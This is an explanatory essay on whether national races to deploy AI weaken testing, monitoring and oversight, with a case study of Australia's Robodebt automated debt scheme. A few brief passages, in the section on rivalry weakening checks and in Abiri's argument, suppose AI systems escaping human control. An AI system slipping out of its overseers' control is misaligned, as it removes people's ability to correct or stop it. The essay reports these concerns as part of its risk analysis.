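# National races to deploy AI and the safety risks of rushing

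## Why states now compete to deploy AI

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. In the frontier race, each wants companies at home to build the most capable AI models. In the deployment race, each tries to get AI into ordinary use in government, industry, schools, hospitals and the military faster than its rivals. Since January 2025, Britain, the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates have all announced plans to speed up adoption, some with percentage targets and deadlines.

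Much of the case for deploying AI quickly draws on a view of economic history in which countries rise by using new technology widely, and inventing it first matters less than people suppose. Diffusion is the usual word for a technology's spread through an economy until it is in ordinary use.

### How diffusion shifts power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against an older theory that a country comes to dominate by holding a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries. A review for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, likens his alternative to a marathon won by the patient and adaptive.

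The argument starts from general-purpose technologies, which many sectors can use and which keep improving. Electricity is the standard example. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding adds another characteristic, which is that the benefits depend on what the adopting industries invent around the technology. Electricity raised productivity once factory owners had reorganised their plants and manufacturers had developed refrigerators and washing machines. Much of the gain therefore arrives well after the invention, in firms that had no part in it.

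Those firms do not have to be in the inventor's country either. In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in a group of rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. The ability to use inventions spreads less easily than the inventions themselves because it depends on people and institutions: many engineers rather than a few brilliant ones, close ties between universities and firms, openness to trade, and public bodies that help small businesses adopt new methods.

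A country that adopts a general-purpose technology across most of its industries gets somewhat faster productivity growth for decades. Even small differences in growth rates compound over that time. After forty years, an economy that grows at 3 per cent a year is nearly 50 per cent larger than it would have been at 2 per cent.

Ding's main historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He thinks the country overtook Britain and Germany because American firms adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry and used them to produce interchangeable parts, made so exactly that any one fits any product of its type. He does not credit American dominance of the key inventions in electricity and chemicals, the glamorous new industries of the period. Skills mattered even in chemistry, where Germany led in invention. Drawing on Ding's work, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Diffusion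 Will Win The AI Race* recounts that American universities trained more chemical engineers, who put European breakthroughs to use.

Ding grants that a country's capacity to invent a technology and its capacity to spread it are similar in many cases. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, and outsiders often lack the unwritten know-how that goes with it. His theory adds something distinctive only where the two capacities differ.

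### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding calls one such case a "diffusion deficit", in which a state is strong at producing new technology but weak at spreading it. He developed the idea in a journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), and retold its historical case, the Soviet Union, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Yet in one comparison of countries across nine fields of technology, it came out best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. Western observers expected it to become a dominant power because of its satellites and doctorates, but a productivity slowdown followed.

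Ding argues that observers of China make the same mistake. His testimony rests on these figures:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Access to and use of information technology, world rank (2017 index) | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing (2018) | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities able to train AI engineers (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |
| Average world rank on innovation indicators (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
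| Average world rank on diffusion indicators (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |

For the last two rows, Ding sorted the components of the Global Innovation Index, which a United Nations agency publishes, into innovation and diffusion. For instance, the quality of a country's top three universities counted as innovation, and the links between universities and businesses counted as diffusion. China's average ranking is 33 places lower for diffusion than for innovation. The United States' is 15 places lower, so both countries have a diffusion deficit, but China's is larger.

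The evidence has weaknesses. All of it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of it concerns computing in general. The count of universities measures research, and only indirectly the training of ordinary engineers, because a university qualifies if it employs a single researcher with one paper at a leading AI conference. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* Ding applied the argument more directly to AI. He cited a Chinese media report that many industrial companies "do not really use large models", because the models did poorly on specialised tasks and cost a lot to adapt. He also pointed to data and censorship rules that hamper suppliers, and to an official estimate that China was short of 5 million AI specialists. He noted that the gap was not unique to China, since only 7 per cent of Americans in a 2024 survey used ChatGPT daily.

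AI use in China has grown quickly since then. By December 2025, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, had used a generative AI product in the previous six months, up from about 249 million a year earlier. A Federal Reserve survey put American use at 54.6 per cent, but it covered only working-age adults, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The Wire China, a business magazine, still found early in 2026 that the top Chinese models had fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but warned that downloaded copies are hard to count. China's deficit in adopting AI may well persist, but its size in 2026 is unknown. Ding also told the senators in 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". By August 2026 the lag was about seven months, according to a comparison by the research group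 Epoch AI that was reported by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

Ding also told the committee that the argument concerns long-run economic growth and is less useful for understanding other links between technology and national security, including military power, prestige and control of supply chains. He said a focus on who invents first may be right in those areas. He made a partial exception for military power, since an army can be the first to field an advanced weapon and still take a long time to equip all its units with it.

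His advice to the senators was therefore unhurried. He wanted more support for community colleges and for centres that help small firms adopt AI, and he rejected the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead. Governments set the two-year deadlines, which don't follow from a theory about decades of growth.

### Two races

*Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a September 2025 paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, compares the frontier race to a sprint and the deployment race to a marathon. It criticizes national security circles in Washington for training for the sprint, whose finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work. The paper argues for preparing instead for a "diffusion marathon".

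The two races involve different people. A few companies with enormous computing budgets run the frontier race, and a state takes part mainly by helping its own companies or hindering foreign ones. In a deployment race the runners are ministries, hospitals, school boards, regiments and ordinary firms, most of which buy or download a model that somebody else built. A country can therefore lead in one and trail in the other. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, reports a Microsoft estimate for early 2026 that placed the United States 21st of 147 countries, with 31.3 per cent of working-age people using generative AI. The figure for the United Arab Emirates was 70.1 per cent. (The Microsoft estimate for the United States is also far below the Federal Reserve's 54.6 per cent, which gives some idea of how much depends on the method of counting.)

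Most governments with the means want to win both.

### From theory to national campaigns

The policy argument was circulating before Ding's book came out. In 2023 ChinaTalk urged American officials to shift their attention from research to adoption, arguing that "diffusion, not development, is the bottleneck". Good Authority's political science podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) names Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak among those who took notice of the book. Its influence on any government is hard to establish, since ministers have plenty of other reasons to want growth.

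The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the request of the science secretary, Peter Kyle, who warned in the foreword that the country "risks falling behind" the United States and China. Clifford advised the government to "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption", starting with the public sector. Under a method he called "Scan > Pilot > Scale", departments would look for promising uses, try them quickly under light purchasing rules, publish the results, and spread whatever worked. He wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. If they proved too cautious, he suggested, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to license trials that override sector rules. The plan also recommends continued funding for the AI Safety Institute,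 the government's own testing body, and new tools to check that AI systems work as intended. A year later, the government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions.

The American plan followed in July 2025 and is franker about rivalry. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It seeks the most powerful systems but, like Ding, holds that economic growth comes from how technology is used. The full text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), identifies slow adoption in large, established organisations as the bottleneck and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. The administration blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Federal agencies are to give access to the leading language models to every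 employee whose work could benefit. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are to compare regularly how far American and rival security services have adopted AI, which makes this a race to deploy AI as well as to develop it.

China announced its AI+ initiative in August 2025. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), a summary of a Davos panel, gives the initiative's targets for the spread of AI agents as 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor on the panel, pointed out that the AI+ document never mentions AGI, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. The Pentagon issued its own AI strategy in January 2026, and the European Union has made AI uptake part of its competitiveness policy.

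Smaller states have set some of the most ambitious targets. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors, services and operations would run on autonomous AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office. Federal bodies will be assessed on how quickly they adopt the tools, India's public broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026). In May the crown prince of Dubai gave the emirate's private sector its own two-year programme, described in the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector*. Officials presented the April plan as a way to make government faster and more responsive. A deadline alone does not make a race, which also requires a state to be concerned about a rival's progress.

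### Models, systems and tests

These campaigns mostly spread software built on large language models. A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to continue any text it receives with likely words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The resulting statements are often true, but the method does not guarantee this. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It reads as smoothly as a correct statement, so a busy official cannot recognize it by its tone.

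Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the parameters so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. These open-weight models suit offices that are not allowed to send their files to an outside company, and the American plan recommends them to businesses and governments for that reason. According to BOFIT, four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese. However, a developer who discovers a fault in an open-weight model cannot fix or withdraw the copies already in use.

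An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction. For example, it might read an application, look up the applicant's record, make a decision and send the letter. The Emirates intend to use this kind of AI. If an agent makes a mistake when it looks up the record, that mistake can carry through to the decision and end up in a letter that has already been sent.

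One way to check an AI system is to test the model by itself, by setting it exam questions or trying to make it produce something dangerous. Clifford praised the AI Safety Institute for "pre-deployment evaluations" of this kind. These tests reveal a good deal about the model but very little about whether a particular benefits office can rely on it, because the office adds its own instructions, data, software and staff.

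Pre-deployment testing in the stricter sense checks that this whole assembly works safely in its intended use before anyone relies on it. For example, the British plan describes a pilot with teachers in which an AI tool marked the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds with 92 per cent accuracy when it could draw on suitably prepared educational material. The result holds for that age group, subject and material, so a school that used the tool for history essays would need a new test.

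Even a good test goes out of date because suppliers update the underlying model, laws change, and staff who checked every answer in the first month check fewer by the sixth. Post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to check a system's outputs and harms while it is in use, can catch faults that pilots were too small to show. But monitoring achieves little unless someone can act on the findings. Oversight refers to the people and bodies with the power and means to examine a system, correct it or stop it.

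## Does a race to deploy make AI less safe?

Testing, monitoring and oversight take time, and a government that believes a rival is pulling ahead has a motive to skimp on them. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, denies that there is an AI arms race, but he thinks that countries which believe in one may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and he called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition" over whose organisations can absorb the technology. That competition is a race to deploy, and believing in it could also lead countries to cut corners, whether or not the belief is true.

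### How rivalry could weaken checks

Many technologies are most dangerous when they are new. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this stage the "break-in period" and argues that intense competition over security can push states to deploy before it has passed. The risks fall because people try the system on a small scale, find the faults and fix them, not merely because time passes. A state that skips this work puts the system into full use with its early faults.

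Rivalry also makes regulation look like a handicap. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, places the race with China at the centre of the Trump administration's turn against regulation. It quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." To someone who fears that outcome, hardly any inspection is worth the delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might even accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of a superintelligent system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Both examples concern the race to build the most advanced AI. They apply to hospitals and benefits offices only if governments also relax the rules on using AI, or if the officials who run those services adopt the same reasoning.

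There are some signs that a race to deploy makes AI less safe. In May 2026 Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* described governments that had shifted from regulating AI to being customers and business partners. The British science ministry has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its officials call such arrangements "collaborations" rather than "procurement". A ministry that both promotes and uses a product is badly placed to supervise it. Privacy International blames the AI race for this shift, but it has better evidence of the deals than of the motive, since a government that simply wanted economic growth might have signed the same agreements.

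Rushed deployment can also be hard to reverse. According to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, people who favour racing often count on the expense of replacing an AI model already built into an organisation's software to keep customers loyal to whoever came first. The same expense would help keep a bad system in use. An office that has laid off the clerks who did the work by hand cannot quickly switch the software off, even if monitoring finds problems.

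### An illustration with two states

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two states each have a new AI system and must choose whether to test it first or ship it immediately. If one ships while the other tests, the one that ships gains 4 from its head start and the other loses 4. A state that ships an untested system also loses 3 from failures. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead.

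If the other state tests, shipping brings 4 − 3 = 1 and testing brings 0. If the other state ships, shipping brings −3 and testing brings −4. Shipping is better in either case, so both states ship and each gets −3, although each would have gotten 0 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

| Version | Both test | Ship while the other tests | Test while the other ships | Both ship | Best choice |
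|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start worth 4 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 | Ship |
| Head start worth 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 | Test |
| Head start worth 1, as felt by officials who bear 0.5 of the failure cost of 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Ship |

If a head start is worth only 1, a state that ships alone ends at −2, and testing is best whatever the other state does. But the officials who decide may bear only part of the harm from a failure. If they bear 0.5 of the 3 points of harm, and patients or benefit claimants bear the other 2.5, shipping looks best to the officials again, and each country still loses 3 when both ship.

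In general, a decision-maker deploys when the head start is worth more than the harm they would personally bear from failures. The illustration also assumes that testing uses up the whole head start, which is more plausible for a year-long trial than for a two-week one. Most of the dispute is about how large these quantities are.

### How much is a head start worth?

Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that every month gained does more for national security than any safety rule could. He argues that giving up safety rules for speed fails even by the standard of national security.

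Giving up safeguards for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, and Abiri thinks leads in AI are short. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, which makes it cheaper for latecomers to catch up. A country that made this trade would therefore accept lasting risks for an advantage of some months.

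The case for this sacrifice also depends on rules slowing things down a lot. Abiri replies that the delay depends on how governments design and fund the rules. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress modernised the process and gave the regulator more resources. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, and the time they took to get authorised fell by 40 per cent. He concedes that bad rules are expensive, and cites an American banking law that added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

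To show that China does regulate AI, he reports that a compulsory security assessment delayed a chatbot from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, by roughly six months. But by August 2026, the gap between the leading American and Chinese models was about seven months on the comparison mentioned earlier, so a six-month review is a large part of a lead that short. This doesn't show that the review was a mistake, but it makes the example awkward for him, because it puts the argument that leads are short in slight tension with the argument that burdens are light.

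Finally, Abiri argues that winning the race does not make a country safer. Rivals soon acquire the same capabilities. In the meantime, weak rules help spread disinformation and cyberattacks, then assistance with biological weapons, and perhaps eventually systems that nobody controls. When each country drops safeguards because the others might, all become more exposed, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

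Nearly all of this concerns the race to build models. A lead in deployment could last longer because of those switching costs. A company whose software runs a foreign country's ministries may keep the contract for years after a rival produces a better model. Abiri mentions this, but his figures on closing gaps measure the quality of models, not how long installed systems stay in use. His case is therefore weaker against a state that wants to export AI quickly than against one that is only automating its own offices, because it is hard to see what the latter loses to a foreign rival by starting three months later.

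Ding's argument and RAND's "diffusion marathon" give a further reason for patience. If national power comes from decades of slightly faster growth, a short delay does little harm. In the earlier example of growth at 3 per cent instead of 2, a country that started on the faster path three months late would be permanently about a quarter of one per cent poorer. That is a real loss, but it is small compared with the gain from forty years of faster growth. The loss from pre-deployment testing should be smaller still, because testing delays one system at a time rather than the whole economy.

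Seeing AI competition as a marathon does not always lead people to favour restraint, however. Just Security's *Rethinking Global AI Race* also says the United States should stop treating AI as a 100-metre dash, yet it recommends "moving with urgency". Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organisations. An official could conclude from either piece that there are more races to hurry in. Politicians who accept the marathon argument would also have to weigh gains over decades, when the next election may be two years away. Ding's reservation about military power still applies too.

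### Who pays when a system fails?

The American computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reply to Abiri in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They doubt that countries have much reason to race each other into unsafe adoption. A careless company can leave other people to suffer the harm from its accidents, but a country that adopts AI carelessly has most of the accidents at home. They compare AI with nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and because people near the plants bore the danger, a backlash in many countries held the industry back.

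In the illustration's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think the state bears the full 3. But the people harmed "at home" may not be the ones who benefit. A minister who announces a new system gets the credit within a week, while people wrongly refused a payment may spend a year proving it. The nuclear comparison also favors their case, because everyone notices a reactor accident. They themselves discuss a less reassuring example, social media, where companies did race each other. Harm was hard to trace to any product, so reputations did not suffer as they do after a plane crash, and regulators were slow.

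They also expect organisations to reject unreliable systems before trusting them with important decisions. They argue that a system must first perform well on less important tasks, and that one that takes its instructions too literally or lacks common sense will fail at these. This seems right as a description of careful organisations. But a national deadline is meant to change how organisations adopt technology, and it can remove the period in which the less important tasks would have exposed the fault.

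Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on how governments behave is now dated. In April 2025 they saw no "rush to adopt AI haphazardly" and pointed to the 700 AI bills that American state legislators had introduced in 2024. The following month the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it never became law. The White House's "try-first" policy, China's targets for AI agents and the Emirati two-year deadline all came later. These are plans and do not prove that anyone has deployed AI haphazardly, but Narayanan and Kapoor said that the speed of adoption was what to watch. They also leave military AI out of their argument, and accept that a government in a great-power conflict could knowingly tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win.

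Another hopeful argument is that fast deployment depends on safety. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) say that people who distrust AI will resist it at work and at home, so Western countries need independent evaluation, transparent governance and protection for workers if they want wide adoption. But their main example, China, weakens this argument. They think China may be years ahead in deployment, partly because its political system has far weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties. Yet in the survey they cite, 72 per cent of people in China trust AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. They explain this by saying that Chinese people have watched technology improve their lives for decades. That is plausible, but it implies that visible benefits can build trust without strict safeguards.

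The argument from trust probably holds where people can refuse to use a system. A shopper can ignore a chatbot, and a firm can cancel its subscription. But people applying for unemployment benefits cannot go elsewhere, so an agency can keep using a system they distrust.

Delay can hurt people too. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro argues that holding back more capable AI would also hold back tools for finding security flaws and testing safeguards. He opposes slowing frontier development but wants more testing and monitoring. Delayed deployment offers a plainer example. If a diagnostic system works, each month of waiting for it harms patients in countries with too few doctors.

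This is a serious reason to deploy quickly, but not to race, because the patient gains the same amount whether or not a rival country already has the system. It also depends on the system working. A system that misses tumours harms people, and testing is how a hospital learns whether it has bought one. Where delay does harm, it may be sensible to pay for faster tests, as the United States did with drugs.

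### A race experiment

All of these arguments include claims about how people behave under competitive pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these claims in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology.

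In each round, the two players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid slightly more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, or half that for a tie. But winners could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. For instance, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

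The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People in the 90 per cent group did not play any more safely than people in the 60 per cent group, and their appetite for risk, which a separate task measured, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Unsafe play was somewhat more common there, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regressions agree on this one.)

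The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing the data. When an opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of playing it next were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the type of model the researchers had planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title, that "falling behind drives unsafe development", is less certain, and the title puts it more strongly than the results support. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was significant only when the analysis accounted for the first round (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

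Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone, which is the comparison one would want. Participants also risked only their own losses, whereas a faulty public system mostly harms people who had no say in it. They were individuals, 44 per cent of them South African, playing for a couple of pounds in an imaginary development race, rather than states deploying systems through ministries, budgets and courts. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. The study does offer a good hypothesis, that people copy a rival's shortcuts, which could be tested among governments.

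### What specialists expect

Expert opinion is firmer than the experimental results, but it is a different kind of evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

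The specialists rated 24 risks for the following five years. They gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the joint highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance (uncertainty range 12.0 to 21.6) of a catastrophic outcome from competitive dynamics if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if governments and companies took practical and cost-effective precautions, one of the largest drops for any of the risks. The specialists therefore seem to think the danger is both large and fairly manageable, although the drop may be large partly because the initial estimate was high.

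The definition covers companies and "state-like actors" that rush to develop, deploy or apply AI for strategic or economic advantage. It combines the frontier race with the deployment race, so nobody can tell how much of the 16.6 per cent comes from rushed deployment by, say, a health ministry. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than good general forecasters did. The figures are informed people's beliefs in late 2025, not accident rates.

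### What would count as evidence in a real case

To show that a race made AI less safe, an investigator needs to know what the agency usually did before relying on a system of this kind, and what it omitted, cut short or delayed this time. Examples include a trial that ended early or a legal review dated after the launch. A hurried launch followed by a bad result isn't enough evidence, because what looks like a shortcut may only be the agency's normal low standard.

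The skipped check must also be one that could have caught the harm. If a system miscalculated payments for people with irregular earnings, and a planned trial would have included such people, the link between the harm and the skipped trial is fairly strong. A link is much harder to establish if the concern is that pupils learned less, for the same reason Narayanan and Kapoor give in the case of social media. Auditors, courts and public inquiries tend to be the best sources because they can demand documents. A supplier's account of its own pilot is much weaker evidence.

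Motive is the hardest part to establish. Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and changes in the rules. Washington's records are more open, but rivalry with China is a respectable reason to give there, so companies that want fewer rules and officials who want savings can cite it too. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits technology companies and politicians. If he is right, they may often use talk of a race to justify shortcuts they want for other reasons.

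Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a race led a government to weaken its safety checks. Papers that officials wrote for colleagues before the decision are better evidence than speeches. Timing also helps. If governments copy their rivals' shortcuts as the players did, a check should weaken soon after a rival's launch. A check that weakened before the launch, or on the eve of an election, needs another explanation. Cost-cutting shows up in budgets, for instance when a treasury counts the savings before anyone has tested the system. Fashion is the more likely cause when a town council with no foreign competitor buys the same product as everyone else in the same few months. If an agency tests ordinary software, such as its payroll system, just as carelessly, the race explains little of the carelessness.

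Several motives will usually be present together, so the question is whether the timetable would have been different without the rival. The available cases are also a skewed sample. Only the rushed systems that fail lead to inquiries, so even a long list of scandals can't show how often haste goes wrong. Failures can also be undercounted, because an agency that has cut its monitoring will record fewer faults.

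## Automated benefit decisions in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

Governments automated welfare decisions well before they talked of a race to deploy AI. Between 2013 and 2019, Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each used an automated decision system to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefits. Such a system is software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. All three governments pursued thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. They wanted to save money or catch fraud, not to compete with other countries, so if a government under foreign pressure later makes the same mistakes, rivalry may not be the reason.

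### Robodebt and income averaging

Most of the public evidence about the Australian scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an independent inquiry that heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Australian law bases income support on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. The Department of Human Services (DHS) also received earnings figures from the tax office, which collected them from employers. For years, when the two sets of figures didn't match, DHS staff investigated only the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact payment details.

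Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, DHS treated the tax figure as sufficient evidence of a debt. Its software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose the job, and properly draw benefits from January to June. They earn A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging shows A$1,000 in all 26, so they seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If that income would have cancelled a payment of A$500 a fortnight, the false debt is A$6,500, and a 10 per cent penalty brings it to A$7,150. Averaging also understates the earnings from July to December, but this doesn't help the recipient, who drew no benefit in those months.

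DHS wrote to people about the mismatch and told them to explain it online. If they didn't reply, it averaged the employer's annual figure. It also did this if they confirmed the figure, which was correct as an annual total, without having warned them that it would. This reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to show that they did not owe a debt, using payslips that could be five years old. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters, because the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

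### Forty-one days to Cabinet

In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. DHS passed the warning on to ministers in a minute dated 12 February 2015, which said the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, told officials to develop the idea and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March they had drafted a Cabinet paper that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was needed, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

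The pressure behind Robodebt was domestic. The government had won office promising to control the budget, and Morrison had called himself a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal problem had disappeared.

DHS trialled the scheme in 2015 with staff doing the work by hand, and only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. This should have worried the department, because it meant most people would probably face averaged debts once the process was automatic. DHS fully launched the online version in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trial, and it had put off testing the screens with users until 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice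 when an employer's name appeared in two versions. The last trial covered around 1,000 people, but DHS then began sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

According to the commission's overview, some of the technical faults came from haste, while other features were deliberate. More time before the launch would probably have fixed the screens, but it would have stopped the averaging only if someone had used it to get proper legal advice.

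A small test could have exposed the fault. DHS had years of files in which staff had worked out people's earnings from employers' records. It could have run the averaging rule on a few hundred of them and compared the results with the debts staff had found. It also had data on how people on benefits earn their money. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, uses department data to show that 20 to 40 per cent of people on the two main payments involved had earnings while receiving them. Spreading earnings evenly would produce wrong figures for anyone in that group whose hours varied.

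### Three years of warnings

The scheme's faults became public within months of the full launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced false debts. Newspapers reported many of these debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the critics.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, opened an inquiry. DSS sent him a new in-house legal opinion supporting averaging, which cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning and falsely told him that DHS had since changed the plan to address it. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules followed the law, and ministers quoted him for the next two years.

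Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions, also kept setting averaged debts aside. DHS corrected those debts as directed but continued to use averaging for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised. Officials kept the averaging even as the programme's name changed. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, lists four names for it.

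Two recipients finally forced the government to act by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the first one's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He advised in September that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and the government stopped relying on it in November, five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public outcry.

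### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It promised refunds in 2020 and paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), he said that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually ...".

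The Royal Commission then obtained thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concluded that one senior official intentionally misled DSS officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution because the key admissions could not be used as evidence in criminal courts.

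In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the first settlement and approved a second, with A$475 million in compensation. The new claim was that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. The judge thought the claim stronger for the period after early 2017 than for 2015, but the settlement means no trial will decide it. Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

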